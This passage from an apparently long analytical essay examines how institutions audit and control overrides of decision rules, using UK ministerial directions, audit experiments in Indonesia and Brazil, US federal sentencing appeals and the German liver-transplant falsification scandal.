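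The four years without a published direction began just as publication became the norm. Publicity may have discouraged ministers from overruling their officials, but officials may also have been reluctant to object. The National Audit Office's *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers' money* (2016) found that accounting officers seemed to lack the confidence to challenge ministers, partly because doing so could harm their careers. Some major projects with clear value-for-money problems went ahead without a direction. One was the health service's National Programme for IT, which began in 2002, so officials were reluctant to object even before the publication rule.

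The audit office accepted that the threat of a direction can stop a bad plan, but nobody knows how often this happens. An override log has the same weakness if it leaves out requests that reviewers refused or applicants withdrew.

Ministers issued at least six directions in 2015. One ordered the Cabinet Office to pay a £3 million grant to Kids Company, a children's charity, although the department's accounting officer had objected that it might be poor value. The charity closed within weeks. The Institute for Government notes that objections are rarely proved right so quickly. Nobody could dismiss the officer's warning as hindsight because he had put it in writing beforehand.

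The 19 directions in 2020 were the most ever in a year, up from an average of fewer than three a year over the previous decade (Institute for Government, 2021). Most concerned support for businesses during the pandemic. Publication probably deters less when overrides are common, because journalists and members of Parliament have limited time to read them.

The published count is also a minimum, because the Treasury does not publish information about confidential directions. An accounting officer must show a confidential direction to the chairs of two parliamentary committees, with the reasons for secrecy and an expected publication date, according to a Treasury answer on the website Parallel Parliament. In March 2026 the Treasury declined to say whether there had been any confidential directions since July 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers* (2026). An institution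 that must keep an override secret can usually still publish the number of secret overrides.

A published reason can have very little substance. In February 2026, the Cabinet Office's accounting officer, Catherine Little, asked Prime Minister Keir Starmer for a direction on a severance payment to Sir Chris Wormald, who was stepping down as Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant. In *Letter from Cat Little CB*, Little (2026) assessed the payment against each test in turn. She was satisfied that it was lawful and feasible, referred propriety to Starmer because of a potential conflict of interest, and could not conclude whether the payment was good value. She added that he could consider the public interest in settling the matter and avoiding distraction.

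Starmer (2026) replied the same day in *Letter from the Prime Minister to Cat Little CB*, citing those considerations and telling her to proceed. Little's letter is a good model for a log entry because it separates the grounds and went to the national auditor and two committee chairs. Starmer's reply is less useful to an auditor because it repeats the reasons Little offered him. Neither letter gives the size of the payment.

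Northern Ireland requires a second approval, usually from its finance minister, before officials can carry out a ministerial direction. Even so, its ministers issued 105 directions between 1998 and October 2022, compared with 82 at Westminster, according to the Northern Ireland Audit Office. The pandemic explains only part of the difference, since Northern Ireland had 18 directions unrelated to COVID-19 from 2020 to 2022, while Westminster had 11. The audit office notes that officials may request a direction to uphold good practice, but also to pass responsibility to a minister. An institution with many recorded objections should therefore check whether its officials are objecting just to protect themselves.

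Departments in Northern Ireland must send the auditor the papers for each direction within four weeks, and some have sent them late or incomplete. A committee of the regional Assembly then examines the direction. After the Assembly dissolved in March 2022, there was no committee, and 14 directions were still awaiting scrutiny when the audit office reported in 2023. The finance department normally publishes a direction only after the committee has considered it, so this gap could delay publication too. A log should set a deadline for publishing each override, even if the check is late.

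### Audits in Indonesia and Brazil

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested whether the prospect of an audit reduces theft from public projects. The experiment covered about 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money and normally faced about a 4% chance of an audit. Before construction, officials in a randomly chosen group of villages learned that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at a village meeting. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much material the builders had used. Olken combined these estimates with local prices and wages to estimate what each road had cost, then compared that figure with what the village claimed to have spent.

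In villages with the normal chance of an audit, about 28% of reported spending was missing. Making an audit certain reduced this by about eight percentage points, so much of the theft continued even when officials knew an auditor was coming. They also gave more project jobs to relatives, perhaps because this was harder for auditors to punish than missing money.

In other villages, Olken tried to increase supervision by residents, inviting them to meetings about the project and sometimes giving them anonymous comment forms. On average, this had little effect on how much money went missing. The comparison supports paying someone to check overrides instead of publishing a list and relying on the public to read it. But the auditors announced their findings in public, so the experiment cannot show how well private audits would have worked.

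In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery, auditing how they had spent federal money, and publishing the findings. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared municipalities that had been audited earlier with others that had not. Because the lottery decided which were audited, the two groups should have been similar beforehand. An earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made subsequent legal action 20% more likely.

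This 8% is not comparable with Olken's reduction of eight percentage points, which was a fall of more than a quarter. Both groups of Brazilian municipalities knew that the lottery might pick them next, so the study measures only the additional effect of having already been audited, not how much the threat of an audit deterred everyone. Olken instead compared the effect of knowing that an audit was certain with that of knowing it was unlikely.

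Avis, Ferraz and Finan also fitted a model of politicians' incentives to their data. They estimated that most of the reduction came from fear of legal and other penalties outside elections, and less from fear of losing votes. If that is right, publishing improper overrides will do much less good when the people responsible face no penalty, as was the case with the monthly reviews of kidney bypasses.

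Neither study is about overriding a decision rule, and improper overrides may be harder to detect than theft from a road project. An engineer can measure missing gravel, but an auditor may have to judge whether a doctor's letter justified an exception.

### How many overrides to check

Suppose auditors examine a random fifth of all overrides and recognise half of the improper ones they see. Each improper override then has a 10% chance of being caught by audit, in addition to the 5% chance of detection in the earlier bribery example. If the two chances are independent, the total chance of detection is 14.5%. With a $100,000 penalty, the smallest bribe an official will accept rises from $5,000 to $14,500, and the share of would-be bribers who pay falls from 61% to 23%. Auditing every override would raise the chance of detection to about 53%, and fewer than 1% of would-be bribers would pay.

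An office that grants 25 overrides a year should therefore audit all of them, which would take only 100 hours at four hours each. An institution with thousands can check a random sample, plus any that look unusual. It should draw the sample after the decisions are made, so that officials cannot take more care over the cases they know auditors will see. Auditors should also examine some refusals, because officials can demand bribes from applicants with strong cases too.

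### What publicity can distort

Publicity can push officials towards popular decisions. Kentucky elects its judges, and the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* argues that changing how judges are selected would help such reforms work as intended. Albright argues that judges may also follow a recommendation to avoid blame. A public log of only overrides makes this worse, because it exposes officials whose corrections turned out badly but not those who let the rule's errors stand. The institution should therefore also publish what happened in a random sample of cases where reviewers refused an override.

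The published record also need not name every official. A minister's job includes answering to the public, so her name should appear on any direction she gives. But a judge or caseworker is supposed to resist public pressure in individual cases, so the institution can give their names to its auditors and publish yearly totals for each decision maker under a code number. The totals should show how many requests each person received, granted and refused, and how the overrides turned out.

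Small totals can be misleading. Suppose reviewers approve 40% of requests on average, and each receives 20 randomly assigned requests a year. An ordinary reviewer has about a 6% chance of approving 12 or more. Among 30 such reviewers, one or two will probably do so by luck, and a newspaper could present them as corrupt. Combining several years' figures reduces this problem, but an unusual total should still lead to an audit before anyone draws conclusions about the reviewer.

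Privacy is a more serious difficulty, because the facts that justify an override are often what a person most wants to keep secret. Publishing a code instead of the explanation helps only if enough other people share the code. If an office grants 25 overrides a year and publishes monthly totals for ten reasons, it spreads 25 people over 120 categories, so most categories that aren't empty will describe just one person. With yearly totals for three broad reasons, each category will average about eight people. The office should still merge any category with fewer than, say, five people.

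Delaying publication also helps when the danger is temporary. For example, a court could keep a witness's override out of the public log until the trial ends. As with confidential ministerial directions, someone outside the office should immediately see the full entry, the reason for the delay and the expected publication date. Without a date, an official could use privacy as an excuse to hide a favour.

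Applicants can also learn from a public log which stories work. If the log quotes a successful plea about a sick parent, the next applicants can copy the wording. Recording a reason code instead gives them less to copy, and the office can require a document for each code. The office should still publish the grounds for an override, because if they were secret, people with good lawyers would learn them anyway and others would not know they could apply.

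The office can check whether publishing its override log encourages false claims by comparing requests before and after. Suppose 40 people a year cite a medical emergency before publication, and documents support 30 of the claims. Afterward, 100 people a year cite one, and documents support 35. Supported claims have risen by five, but unsupported claims have risen by 55. The office should then keep medical emergency as a ground for an override but ask for stronger evidence at the start, such as a form sent directly by the hospital. It should also limit the use of "other" as a reason code, or officials will put the most doubtful cases there.

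### A sample log entry

The entry below is for an invented case in which a housing lottery assigned a witness a flat next door to the man she had testified against.

| Field | Sample entry | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Case number and rule version | H-0412, lottery rules version 3 | Auditor |
| Rule's result | Flat 14, Block C | Auditor |
| Request | Different flat of the same size, requested by the applicant on June 3 | Auditor |
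| Ground | Code 4, threat to safety | Public, in yearly totals |
| Fact relied on | The man she testified against lives in Flat 15 | Auditor |
| Evidence | Court record, which the clerk obtained directly from the court | Auditor |
| Why the rule missed it | The lottery does not consider who lives nearby | Auditor and the people who maintain the rule |
| Result of the override | Flat 6, Block F, of equal size and rent | Auditor |
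| Effect on others | No applicant lost a place or moved down the list | Public, in yearly totals |
| Decision | Approved by four votes to one on June 5 at 15:40, with each reviewer's name and vote | Auditor; public sees totals by reviewer code |
| Contacts and conflicts | One call from the applicant's lawyer on June 4; no reviewer knows the applicant | Auditor |
| Date of effect and objections | June 10; no objections | Auditor |
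| Audit | Auditor confirmed the evidence and grounds on July 2 | Public, in yearly totals |
| Later outcome | Check in 12 months whether she still lives there safely | Auditor; public sees totals |

As with waiting periods, the software should record the times itself, and also fill in the rule's result. Staff who find a mistake should add a correction and leave the original entry in place. They should use the same form for refused and withdrawn requests, and for any change made outside the procedure, such as replacing a name in a lottery file.

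Reviewers should record every contact about a case, including those from their own managers, because a bribe or a favour may begin with a phone call that appears nowhere in the application. The field for contacts is easy to leave out. An auditor who later finds an unrecorded call has a reason to look more closely, even if the documents are in order.

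## Review on appeal only

An override log helps auditors find improper overrides after officials have granted them. An institution can also bar everyone who deals with applicants from overriding decisions. The first decision-maker then records the facts and applies the rule, and only a separate body, working from a written record, may change the result. A benefits clerk who thinks the formula has treated a claimant badly can only tell him how to appeal.

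The clerk has no override to sell, but she could still falsify the facts. An applicant could try to bribe the appeal body instead, but this is harder if the institution picks three reviewers at random after the file is complete and two of them must agree. In the earlier bribery example, having to pay two people instead of one cuts the share of would-be bribers who pay from 61% to about 37%.

The written record also limits pleading, because reviewers never meet the applicant and an auditor can later see everything they relied on. But applicants can't benefit from facts nobody wrote down, so reviewers should be able to send a case back for more evidence.

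Sentencing in US federal courts is a close but imperfect test of this design, because trial judges could depart from the guidelines themselves, and appeal courts then decided whether to let the departure stand. The history therefore shows how far the threat of reversal restrains people who can override decisions, but not what happens when they have no such power. It is still useful because Congress and the Supreme Court changed the standard of review several times while the guidelines stayed much the same.

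### How appeal courts reviewed federal sentences

Before the guidelines, appeal courts hardly ever reviewed a sentence that fell within the limits set by statute. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, cites a 1974 study in which judges read identical reports on the same defendants. One defendant got three years from one judge and 20 years from another.

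The guidelines applied to crimes committed after November 1, 1987. A judge could depart from the range only for a circumstance that the Sentencing Commission had not adequately considered, and had to justify her reasons to the appeal court. Prosecutors could appeal a departure below the range, and defendants could appeal one above it. In 25 cities where courts assigned cases more or less at random, the expected difference between two judges' sentences fell from 17% (4.9 months) just before the guidelines to 11% (3.9 months) in the years after.

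The law did not make clear how closely appeal courts should examine a departure. The Supreme Court settled the question in *Koon v. United States* (1996), which concerned two police officers convicted over the beating of Rodney King. Their sentencing range began at 70 months, and the judge gave them 30. The appeal court considered the departure afresh and rejected it. The Supreme Court held that the appeal court should have reversed the judge only for an abuse of discretion, meaning a mistake of law or a clearly unreasonable judgement.

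Congress thought this deference had produced too many lenient sentences, especially for sex offences against children. In 2003 the PROTECT Act required appeal courts to reconsider departures in full, and for some offences it limited judges to the grounds for leniency listed in the guidelines. Courts also had to report each sentence to the Commission, which had to give the Attorney General, on request, data identifying the judge. *Review of Sentencing Departures* (Goldstein, 2004) describes a judge who withdrew from a case to avoid imposing a sentence that the appeal court had prescribed. The judge, who had presided over two jury trials, complained that the new standard made the trial judge "superfluous".

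*Booker Rules* (Baron-Evans and Stith, 2012) explains that in *Booker* (2005) the Supreme Court struck out the two provisions that made the sentencing guidelines binding. One confined departures to limited circumstances, and the other set the standard of review that enforced this limit. Appeal courts would now ask only whether a sentence was reasonable. Many still treated the guidelines as close to binding, according to *Rita, Gall and Kimbrough*, written by Federal Defenders, lawyers who represent federal defendants.

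Three decisions in 2007 clarified the change. *Rita* let appeal courts presume that a sentence within the range was reasonable. *Gall* barred them from presuming that a sentence outside it was unreasonable and restored review for abuse of discretion. The judge in *Gall* had given probation to a man who left a drug ring years before his arrest, though his range began at 30 months in prison. *Kimbrough* let judges depart from the range because they disagreed with the guidelines' policy.

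By then, judges could go outside the range through either a departure or a variance. They had to give the parties notice before departing on a ground that nobody had raised, but the Supreme Court held in *Irizarry* (2008) that they did not have to do so before a variance. The U.S. Sentencing Commission says this decision deepened the shift away from departures. When the Commission deleted departures in 2025, it moved the old provisions to an appendix for historical reference, except the one that rewards defendants who help investigators (The Federal Docket's *2025 U.S. Sentencing Guidelines Go Into Effect*). An institution that offers two routes to the same override should expect people to choose the less demanding one, and the safeguards on the other route may then protect very little.

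### Differences between judges

The outcome of a case should not depend on which judge hears it. Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, linked almost 400,000 defendants to the judges who sentenced them and found that differences between judges had doubled since the guidelines became advisory. The 2013 working paper gives detailed figures for about 270,000 cases, all from courthouses where cases appeared to be randomly assigned to judges.

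The table shows how far a judge one standard deviation from the average differed from her colleagues in the same courthouse. Such a judge is harsher, or more lenient, than about five in six of them. The figures adjust for the offence, the criminal record and the defendant's background. The last column leaves out sentences that judges lowered at the prosecutor's request as a reward for the defendant's help.

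| Period | Review of sentences outside the range | Sentence length, all cases | Sentence length, no mandatory minimum charged | Chance of a sentence below the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Koon*, 2000 to 2003 | Abuse of discretion | 2.6 months | 1.6 months | 4.3 points |
| PROTECT Act, 2003 to 2005 | Full reconsideration | 4.0 months | 3.2 months | 3.2 points |
| *Booker*, 2005 to 2007 | Reasonableness | 4.7 months | 2.4 months | 5.9 points |
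| *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, 2007 to 2009 | Abuse of discretion | 5.3 months | 3.3 months | 7.4 points |

The doubling in sentence length, from 2.6 to 5.3 months, is weaker evidence against deferential review than it looks. Half the increase came under the PROTECT Act, when review was strictest and the guidelines still bound judges. In cases without a mandatory minimum, judges differed about as much under the PROTECT Act as they did after *Gall*. Something other than the standard of review must have contributed.

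Differences among judges in their willingness to go below the range followed the law more closely. They were smallest under the PROTECT Act and largest after *Gall*. The fall from 4.3 to 3.2 points could be chance, but the later rise to 7.4 is much too large to be chance. The standard of review may not explain all of this, because the PROTECT Act also changed the permitted grounds for departure and the reporting of sentences, and *Booker* changed the force of the guidelines. The rise from 5.9 to 7.4 points after *Gall* comes closest to showing the effect of deference alone, though *Kimbrough* also gave judges a new reason to depart.

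Judges had less to fear from an appeal after *Gall*. Yang calculates that appeal courts reversed or sent back 36% of the sentencing decisions they reviewed in 2006 and 26% in 2008. These rates cover only the cases that someone appealed. People with weaker cases may stop appealing when review becomes more deferential, so the loss of protection could be larger than the ten-point drop.

Fischman and Schanzenbach (2011) offer a better test in *Do Standards of Review Matter?* because they compared periods of strict and deferential review. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents were more lenient than those appointed by Republicans, and the difference grew significantly when review was deferential. This suggests that the threat of reversal affects judges' decisions.

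The threat did not restrain every judge. Judges appointed before the guidelines existed departed from them more often and gave shorter sentences than later appointees, and the standard of review did not significantly change this gap. Fischman and Schanzenbach suggest that review restrains a judge only to the extent that she respects the system it enforces. Experience may build that respect, since Yang found that judges appointed after *Booker*, who had never sentenced under binding guidelines, were more likely to go outside the range in either direction.

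Review on appeal is therefore a weak control over officials who hold an override power and do not mind being reversed. Giving the power only to the appeal body avoids this problem, because a clerk who dislikes the formula has no authority to depart from it. The institution must then make sure that the appeal body's members accept the rule's purpose, since there may be nobody above them to review their decisions.

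### Whether discretion widened the racial gap

Differences between judges do not show whether any group of defendants fared worse. In 2010 the Sentencing Commission reported that the gap between Black and white men's sentences in otherwise similar cases had grown from 5.5% to 23.3% after *Booker* and the decisions that followed it. This would be a strong argument for strict review if judges' new freedom had caused the increase.

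Yang (2015), in *Free at Last?*, found a smaller increase. Before *Booker*, Black defendants received sentences about 2.5 months longer than those of white defendants with the same offence level, criminal record and type of crime. Afterwards the gap was about two months wider, an increase equal to 4% of the average sentence. The gap grew most after the Supreme Court made review more deferential in 2007, and more among judges appointed after *Booker*.

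Starr and Rehavi (2013), in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, found no evidence that *Booker* had increased the racial gap in sentencing, which did not jump just after the decision and may have narrowed slightly. They linked records from four federal agencies to follow cases from arrest to sentence, and compared Black and white male US citizens arrested for similar offences. They excluded immigration cases.

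Part of the disagreement is about which defendants count as similar. Suppose police arrest a Black man and a white man for the same conduct. The prosecutor brings a heavier charge against the Black man, so his guideline range begins at 60 months and the white man's at 50. The judge gives each man the minimum of his range. A study that compares defendants with the same range would find no gap, because each man got what the guidelines recommended, but one that compares people arrested for the same conduct would find a gap of 20%.

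If the judge noticed the heavier charge and gave the Black man 55 months, the first study would show her favouring him, while the second would show her halving the gap. The Commission used the first approach, and Starr and Rehavi used the second. Their approach tests whether the same conduct leads to the same punishment, which is what most people care about, although an arrest record is an imperfect measure of what someone did.

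This difference cannot fully explain why Yang disagrees with Starr and Rehavi. When Yang compared defendants by arrest offence, the gap still widened by about 2.6 months. The margin of error is wide, from less than half a month to almost five months.

Timing matters more. Starr and Rehavi looked for a sudden break in January 2005, because a gradual change could have many other causes, such as new prosecutors or a different mix of crimes. Their method isolates the immediate effect of *Booker* well, but it cannot detect the effect of a decision made almost three years later. Yang averaged over the years up to 2010, which captures slower changes in judges' behaviour but may also attribute changes to the law that had other causes.

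So both studies could be right if *Booker* had little immediate effect and the gap grew after *Gall*. However, Starr and Rehavi also estimated the trend from 2003 to 2009 and found that the gap had, if anything, narrowed slightly. That estimate is imprecise, but it conflicts with Yang's. The evidence that deferential review widened the racial gap is therefore suggestive at best.

The gap also changed considerably while the law stayed the same. According to the Federal Defenders' *Federal Defender Fact Sheet* (2018), one of the Commission's own models showed a gap of 14.2% in 1999, when the guidelines were binding, no gap in 2002, and a gap of 7.4% between *Booker* and *Gall*. The defenders have an interest in preserving judges' discretion, but these shifts are a fair reason to doubt any explanation that relies on a single legal change.

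### Prosecutors and mandatory minimums

The studies agree that mandatory minimum charges are important. A mandatory minimum is a sentence set by statute that the judge usually cannot go below, and *Booker* left these untouched. Starr and Rehavi found that from 2007 to 2009, prosecutors were nearly twice as likely to bring such a charge against a Black man as against a white man with a similar arrest and record. That choice explained at least half, and possibly all, of a remaining 10% gap in sentences. Starr and Rehavi caution that this does not prove discrimination, because prosecutors may have known relevant facts that the data omit.

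Mandatory minimums can widen the racial gap in sentences even when a judge treats everyone alike. Suppose a judge wants to cut every sentence by 10 months, but a minimum prevents the cut for 40% of Black defendants and 25% of white defendants. The average cut is then 6 months for Black defendants and 7.5 months for white defendants, so the gap grows by 1.5 months. Yang's main comparison adjusts for whether a mandatory minimum applied, which should remove some of this effect but perhaps not all.

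In *Racial Disparities Under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines*, Fischman and Schanzenbach (2012) examined four changes in the law. They found larger racial gaps after the later Supreme Court decisions, but attributed the increase to mandatory minimums rather than to judges. They concluded that judges' discretion might even reduce racial disparity.

Prosecutors also seem to have adjusted to the judges. Yang found that after *Booker*, Black defendants became more likely than white defendants to face a mandatory minimum that determined their sentence. Starr and Rehavi found a similar increase in charges, though it seemed short-lived. In the study of differences between judges, Yang concludes that prosecutors appear to choose these charges partly based on which judge has the case, possibly by filing new charges after the court assigns it.

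Cases without mandatory minimums showed smaller differences between judges in every period. Some of this is expected because these cases carry shorter sentences, which leave less room for judges to differ. But if prosecutors threaten heavier charges against defendants who appear before lenient judges, the prosecutors cause some of the apparent disagreement between judges.

Stricter review of judges could therefore make matters worse by giving the prosecutor's choice of charge more influence over the sentence. An agency has the same problem if a caseworker decides which of several formulas applies to a claim. The appeal body should be able to review that choice too, because otherwise the caseworker has a power much like an override but without its controls.

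### The errors that strict review protected

Strict review makes officials follow the rule whether or not the rule is right. The best-known example is sentencing for crack cocaine. Under the guidelines, which followed a 1986 statute, selling crack carried the same sentence as selling 100 times as much powder cocaine. Most people sentenced for crack offences were Black.

Derrick Kimbrough's sentencing range for crack and powder cocaine offences and a gun charge began at 19 years. If all the cocaine had been powder, it would have begun at about eight years. The judge thought the crack-to-powder ratio was unjust and gave him 15 years. The appeal court reversed, holding that a judge could not go below the range simply by disagreeing with the ratio. The Supreme Court restored the sentence in 2007.

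The Commission had tried to amend the rule for everyone, but in 1995 Congress rejected its proposal to treat the two drugs equally. Congress did not reduce the ratio to about 18 to 1 until 2010. When the people who maintain a rule cannot correct it, overrides may be the only relief for many years.

A study of consistency can also miss a flaw in the rule itself, such as the crack ratio. If every judge had applied the ratio faithfully, differences between judges would have been small, but every crack sentence would still have been too long. Comparing defendants with the same guideline range would not reveal the problem either, because the ratio is built into the range. Baron-Evans and Stith argue that judges' greater freedom after *Booker* reduced racial disparity that came from the guidelines.

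Later figures from Chicago support their doubts about treating disagreement as error. Between 2011 and 2017, the harshest and most lenient of 24 federal judges were 49.5 percentage points apart, measured against the city's average. But Law360 reports that even the harshest judges gave sentences below the guideline minimum on average. The sentencing scholar Douglas Berman sees this as evidence of growing dissatisfaction with overly severe guidelines. If nearly every reviewer changes a rule's results in the same direction, the institution should check whether the rule is wrong before blaming the reviewers.

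Strict review can also hide such a pattern. Congress expected judges to explain their departures so that the Commission could study the reasons and revise the guidelines. Baron-Evans and Stith contend that the binding system largely ended reasoned departures, so the Commission had less to learn from. They cite a 2010 survey in which 75% of trial judges thought advisory guidelines served the purposes of sentencing best, and only 3% chose the system before *Booker*. The survey is weak evidence because advisory guidelines give judges more authority, which gives them a reason to prefer those guidelines.

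Bibas and Schanzenbach, writing with Emerson Tiller, accept that the guidelines may be too harsh but argue that this is no reason to undermine them. In their view, the threat of reversal makes judges take account of policy choices that belong to the legislature or the Commission. They have a point, because if one judge overrides a severe rule, another may later override a lenient one. But their argument is much stronger where someone can and does correct the rule.

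Gertner (2021), in *Apprendi/Booker and Anemic Appellate Review*, argues that appeal courts were well placed to criticise the sentencing guidelines and hold the Sentencing Commission to account, but largely failed to do so. An appeal body for a benefits formula could be required to report any fault that affects other claimants, and the agency could have 90 days to amend the formula or explain publicly why it will not. The body could then refuse to make an exception for one claimant without leaving others subject to the same fault.

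### How much deference to give

In federal sentencing, more deference on appeal meant more overrides, because appeal courts were deferring to a judge who might already have overridden the rule. When the first decision-maker can only apply the rule, deference leaves the rule's result in place. An agency that copies the federal courts' language without noticing this difference could increase overrides when it means to reduce them, or the reverse.

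Suppose a rule's results typically miss the right sentence by ten months, and the reviewers' own views miss by five. Suppose also that the two errors are independent and normally distributed, and that harm grows with the square of the error. If the reviewers replaced every result with their own view, they would remove 75% of the harm. The table shows what happens if they change a result only when they disagree with it by more than a set amount, assuming every case reaches them.

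| Smallest disagreement that justifies a change | Share of results changed | Share of the possible benefit kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (full reconsideration) | 100% | 100% |
| 10 months | 37% | 85% |
| 15 months | 18% | 61% |
| 20 months | 7% | 36% |

A ten-month threshold leaves almost two-thirds of the results unchanged and keeps 85% of the benefit, because small disagreements do little harm and are often the reviewers' mistakes. An institution that cares a lot about commitment value might prefer 15 or 20 months. If the reviewers' views were also off by ten months, no threshold would help on average. The institution should therefore measure how accurate its reviewers are before it chooses a standard.

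The threshold must also leave little room for argument. "Reasonable" gave appeal courts so little guidance that the Supreme Court had to explain it again within three years. An agency can instead let reviewers change an award only if they find it wrong by at least 20% and show the calculation. Applicants with small complaints would then have less reason to appeal.

An appeal court can apply different standards of review to different questions. It has good reason to defer to the trial judge on facts, because a judge who has watched witnesses for weeks knows more about their honesty than a court reading a transcript. The appeal court has no such disadvantage in deciding whether the law permits a particular ground for an exception, and reconsidering that question in full helps applicants with the same argument get the same answer. O'Hear proposes a sliding scale that would strengthen the role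 of appeal courts but allow more deference where local circumstances matter most.

A drawback of separate standards is that officials may describe a decision in whichever way attracts the least scrutiny. Schanzenbach and Tiller (2005), in *Strategic Judging Under the United States Sentencing Guidelines*, set out a theory in which judges facing review choose between adjusting the facts and departing openly from the guidelines. Reviewers who defer on facts should at least see the evidence for any fact that changes the result.

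### Who may appeal

Claimants appeal only the mistakes that hurt them, so an appeal system that only they can use is biased towards higher awards. Suppose a formula decides 1,000 benefit awards and gets 60 wrong, half of them $2,000 too low and half $2,000 too high. The errors cancel out, so total spending is correct. Only claimants may appeal, and reviewers correct 20 of the 30 low awards. A hundred claimants whose awards were right also appeal, and five of them persuade reviewers to add $2,000 each.

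Appeals have reduced the number of wrong awards from 60 to 45. But 35 of the remaining 45 are too high and only ten are too low, and the agency overspends by $50,000. If it responds by cutting every award slightly, people who never appeal will pay for those who do.

One-sided appeals also affect first decisions wherever officials have discretion. An official who dislikes being reversed will learn which mistakes nobody can challenge. If only prosecutors could appeal, a judge unsure whether to give 40 months or 50 would be safer choosing 50. Federal law formally avoided this by letting each side appeal the departures that hurt it. But more than 95% of federal convictions come from guilty pleas, as Starr and Rehavi note, and plea agreements often require the defendant to waive most of the right to appeal without always binding the prosecutor in the same way.

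An institution may want some bias in its appeals. Many people think punishing someone too much is worse than punishing them too little, so a court could reasonably make harsh sentences easier to appeal than lenient ones. It should state that preference openly and build it into the standard of review, so that everyone can see how strong it is. A bias serves no such purpose if it arises only because one side has better lawyers or the other has signed away its rights.

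The person affected should always be able to appeal, and the law may require this for automated decisions. Someone else must be able to appeal decisions in that person's favor. On a waiting list, this could be an advocate for the people whom an override would move down. For a benefit paid from public funds, it could be an auditor who reads a random sample of the awards that nobody has appealed. In the example, a sample of 200 would include about seven of the 30 awards that were too high. The auditor should have only a short time to object, such as 30 days, because otherwise a family may have to repay money it has already spent on rent.

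The same auditor needs the right to challenge the appeal body's decisions. An applicant who has bought an improper override will not complain, and under this design the clerk who first applied the rule may be the only other person who knows that the result has changed. The institution should send the clerk the reviewers' written reasons and let her refer the case to the auditor if the facts they give do not match her file.

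## Stopping manipulation of the facts the rule relies on

An appeal body that works from a written record can correct a bad result only if the record is true. Closing or heavily guarding the override path gives people more reason to falsify the record, because a false fact changes the result without anyone requesting an exception.

Minnesota's sentencing guidelines offer some evidence that limiting discretion over a decision shifts pressure to the facts behind it. The guidelines limited the sentences judges could give but not the charges prosecutors could bring, and the charge helps determine the recommended sentence. *Negotiated Pleas Under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (Schulhofer and Nagel, 1989) cites a state evaluation covering 1978 to 1982. The share of cases with bargaining over the sentence fell from 60% to 26%, while the share with bargaining over the charge rose from 21% to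 31%. The rise was less than a third of the fall, so much of the old bargaining was not replaced by charge bargaining. But in the state's second-largest county, sentence bargaining almost disappeared and charge bargaining tripled.

### How German hospitals made patients look sicker

Eurotransplant ranks German liver patients mainly by their MELD score, which at the time of the scandal came from three blood measurements. Bilirubin rises as the liver fails, creatinine rises as the kidneys fail, and the INR rises as blood clots more slowly. The formula includes the term 9.57 × ln(creatinine), with creatinine capped at 4 mg/dl. Dialysis lowers creatinine without curing the kidneys, so the rule set creatinine to 4 mg/dl for every dialysis patient.

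Otto (2013), in *Regelverstöße in der Transplantationsmedizin*, gives the example of a patient with a creatinine of 1.2 and a score of 23. Falsely reporting dialysis adds 9.57 × ln(4/1.2), or about 11.5 points, and raises the score to 34. According to Otto, staff could also fake the blood tests by adding urine to a sample, putting extra citrate in the tube so that the blood seemed to clot slowly, sending in another patient's blood, or giving the patient a blood-thinning drug before the test. Some hospitals also misreported the number and size of tumours, or listed patients who had not gone the required six months without alcohol.

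The scandal came to light when an anonymous caller reported illicit practices at the university hospital in Göttingen to the foundation that coordinates organ donation in Germany, according to Rehsmann's *A revealing scandal* (2023). Zeier recalls in *The Silence of Organizations* (2021) that rumours of manipulation had already circulated at the transplant society's annual meetings for a year or two. But DW's *Transplant scandal* (2012) reported that overseers checked only 1% to 5% of cases, and not systematically.

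Inspectors then examined all 24 German liver programmes, starting with transplants from 2010 and 2011. They found signs of systematic or deliberate false statements at four of them.

| Hospital | Patients checked | Patients with rule violations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Göttingen | 105 | 79 | 75% |
| Münster | 67 | 26 | 39% |
| Leipzig | 265 | 76 | 29% |
| Rechts der Isar, Munich | 135 | 38 | 28% |
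| The other 20 programmes | 610 | 77 | 13% |

These shares, calculated from Otto's figures, probably overstate how common violations were, because inspectors checked more cases wherever they found repeated problems. Not every violation was a falsification. At Leipzig, inspectors found violations for 53 recipients from 2010 and 2011, while the hospital had manipulated data for 37, according to a document published by FragDenStaat. Münster's hospital rejected the accusations, according to the broadcaster BRF.

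Money seems to have been a minor motive. A surgeon at another of the hospitals involved told Rehsmann that colleagues judged one another by how many transplants they performed. That hospital's annual total had risen from 47 to 85 after it hired surgeons to expand the programme. Sociologists cited by Rehsmann found that manipulation occurred at hospitals in good standing, not at those struggling to reach the minimum number of transplants, so auditors who looked only at weak performers would have missed it.

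Manipulation was also easy. A single doctor could decide to put a patient on the list, and Zeier notes that treating doctors could enter data directly into Eurotransplant's database. Staff tended to follow their chief's instructions over the official guidelines.

Prosecutors charged Göttingen's former head of transplant surgery with 11 counts of attempted manslaughter and three of causing bodily harm resulting in death. A state court acquitted him in 2015, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld the acquittal in 2017. Falsifying the data was not a crime at the time, and nobody could establish whether any patient had died because of it. The courts also considered the six-month alcohol rule unconstitutional, because it denied life-saving treatment to people who needed it.

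The acquittal exposes a gap that other institutions may also have. Moving one patient up a list harms someone further down, but it is rarely possible to prove who that was or what would have happened to them. The law or the institution's own rules should therefore punish the false entry itself.

Deceased donors in Germany fell by 13% in 2012, from 1,200 to 1,046, and by another 18% year on year in the first quarter of 2013, according to Stafford (2013), in *German transplant group fights to regain public trust*. The donation foundation mainly blamed the scandal. The scandal may not explain the whole decline, since Verrel (2020), in *Manipulation of medical patient data in organ transplantation as attempted homicide?*, notes that donations were already falling, and an anonymous email in 2011 had blamed the foundation's own management. But the faster fall after the news broke is consistent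 with a loss of trust, and it left patients at honest hospitals waiting for organs too.

### The reforms and what inspectors found later

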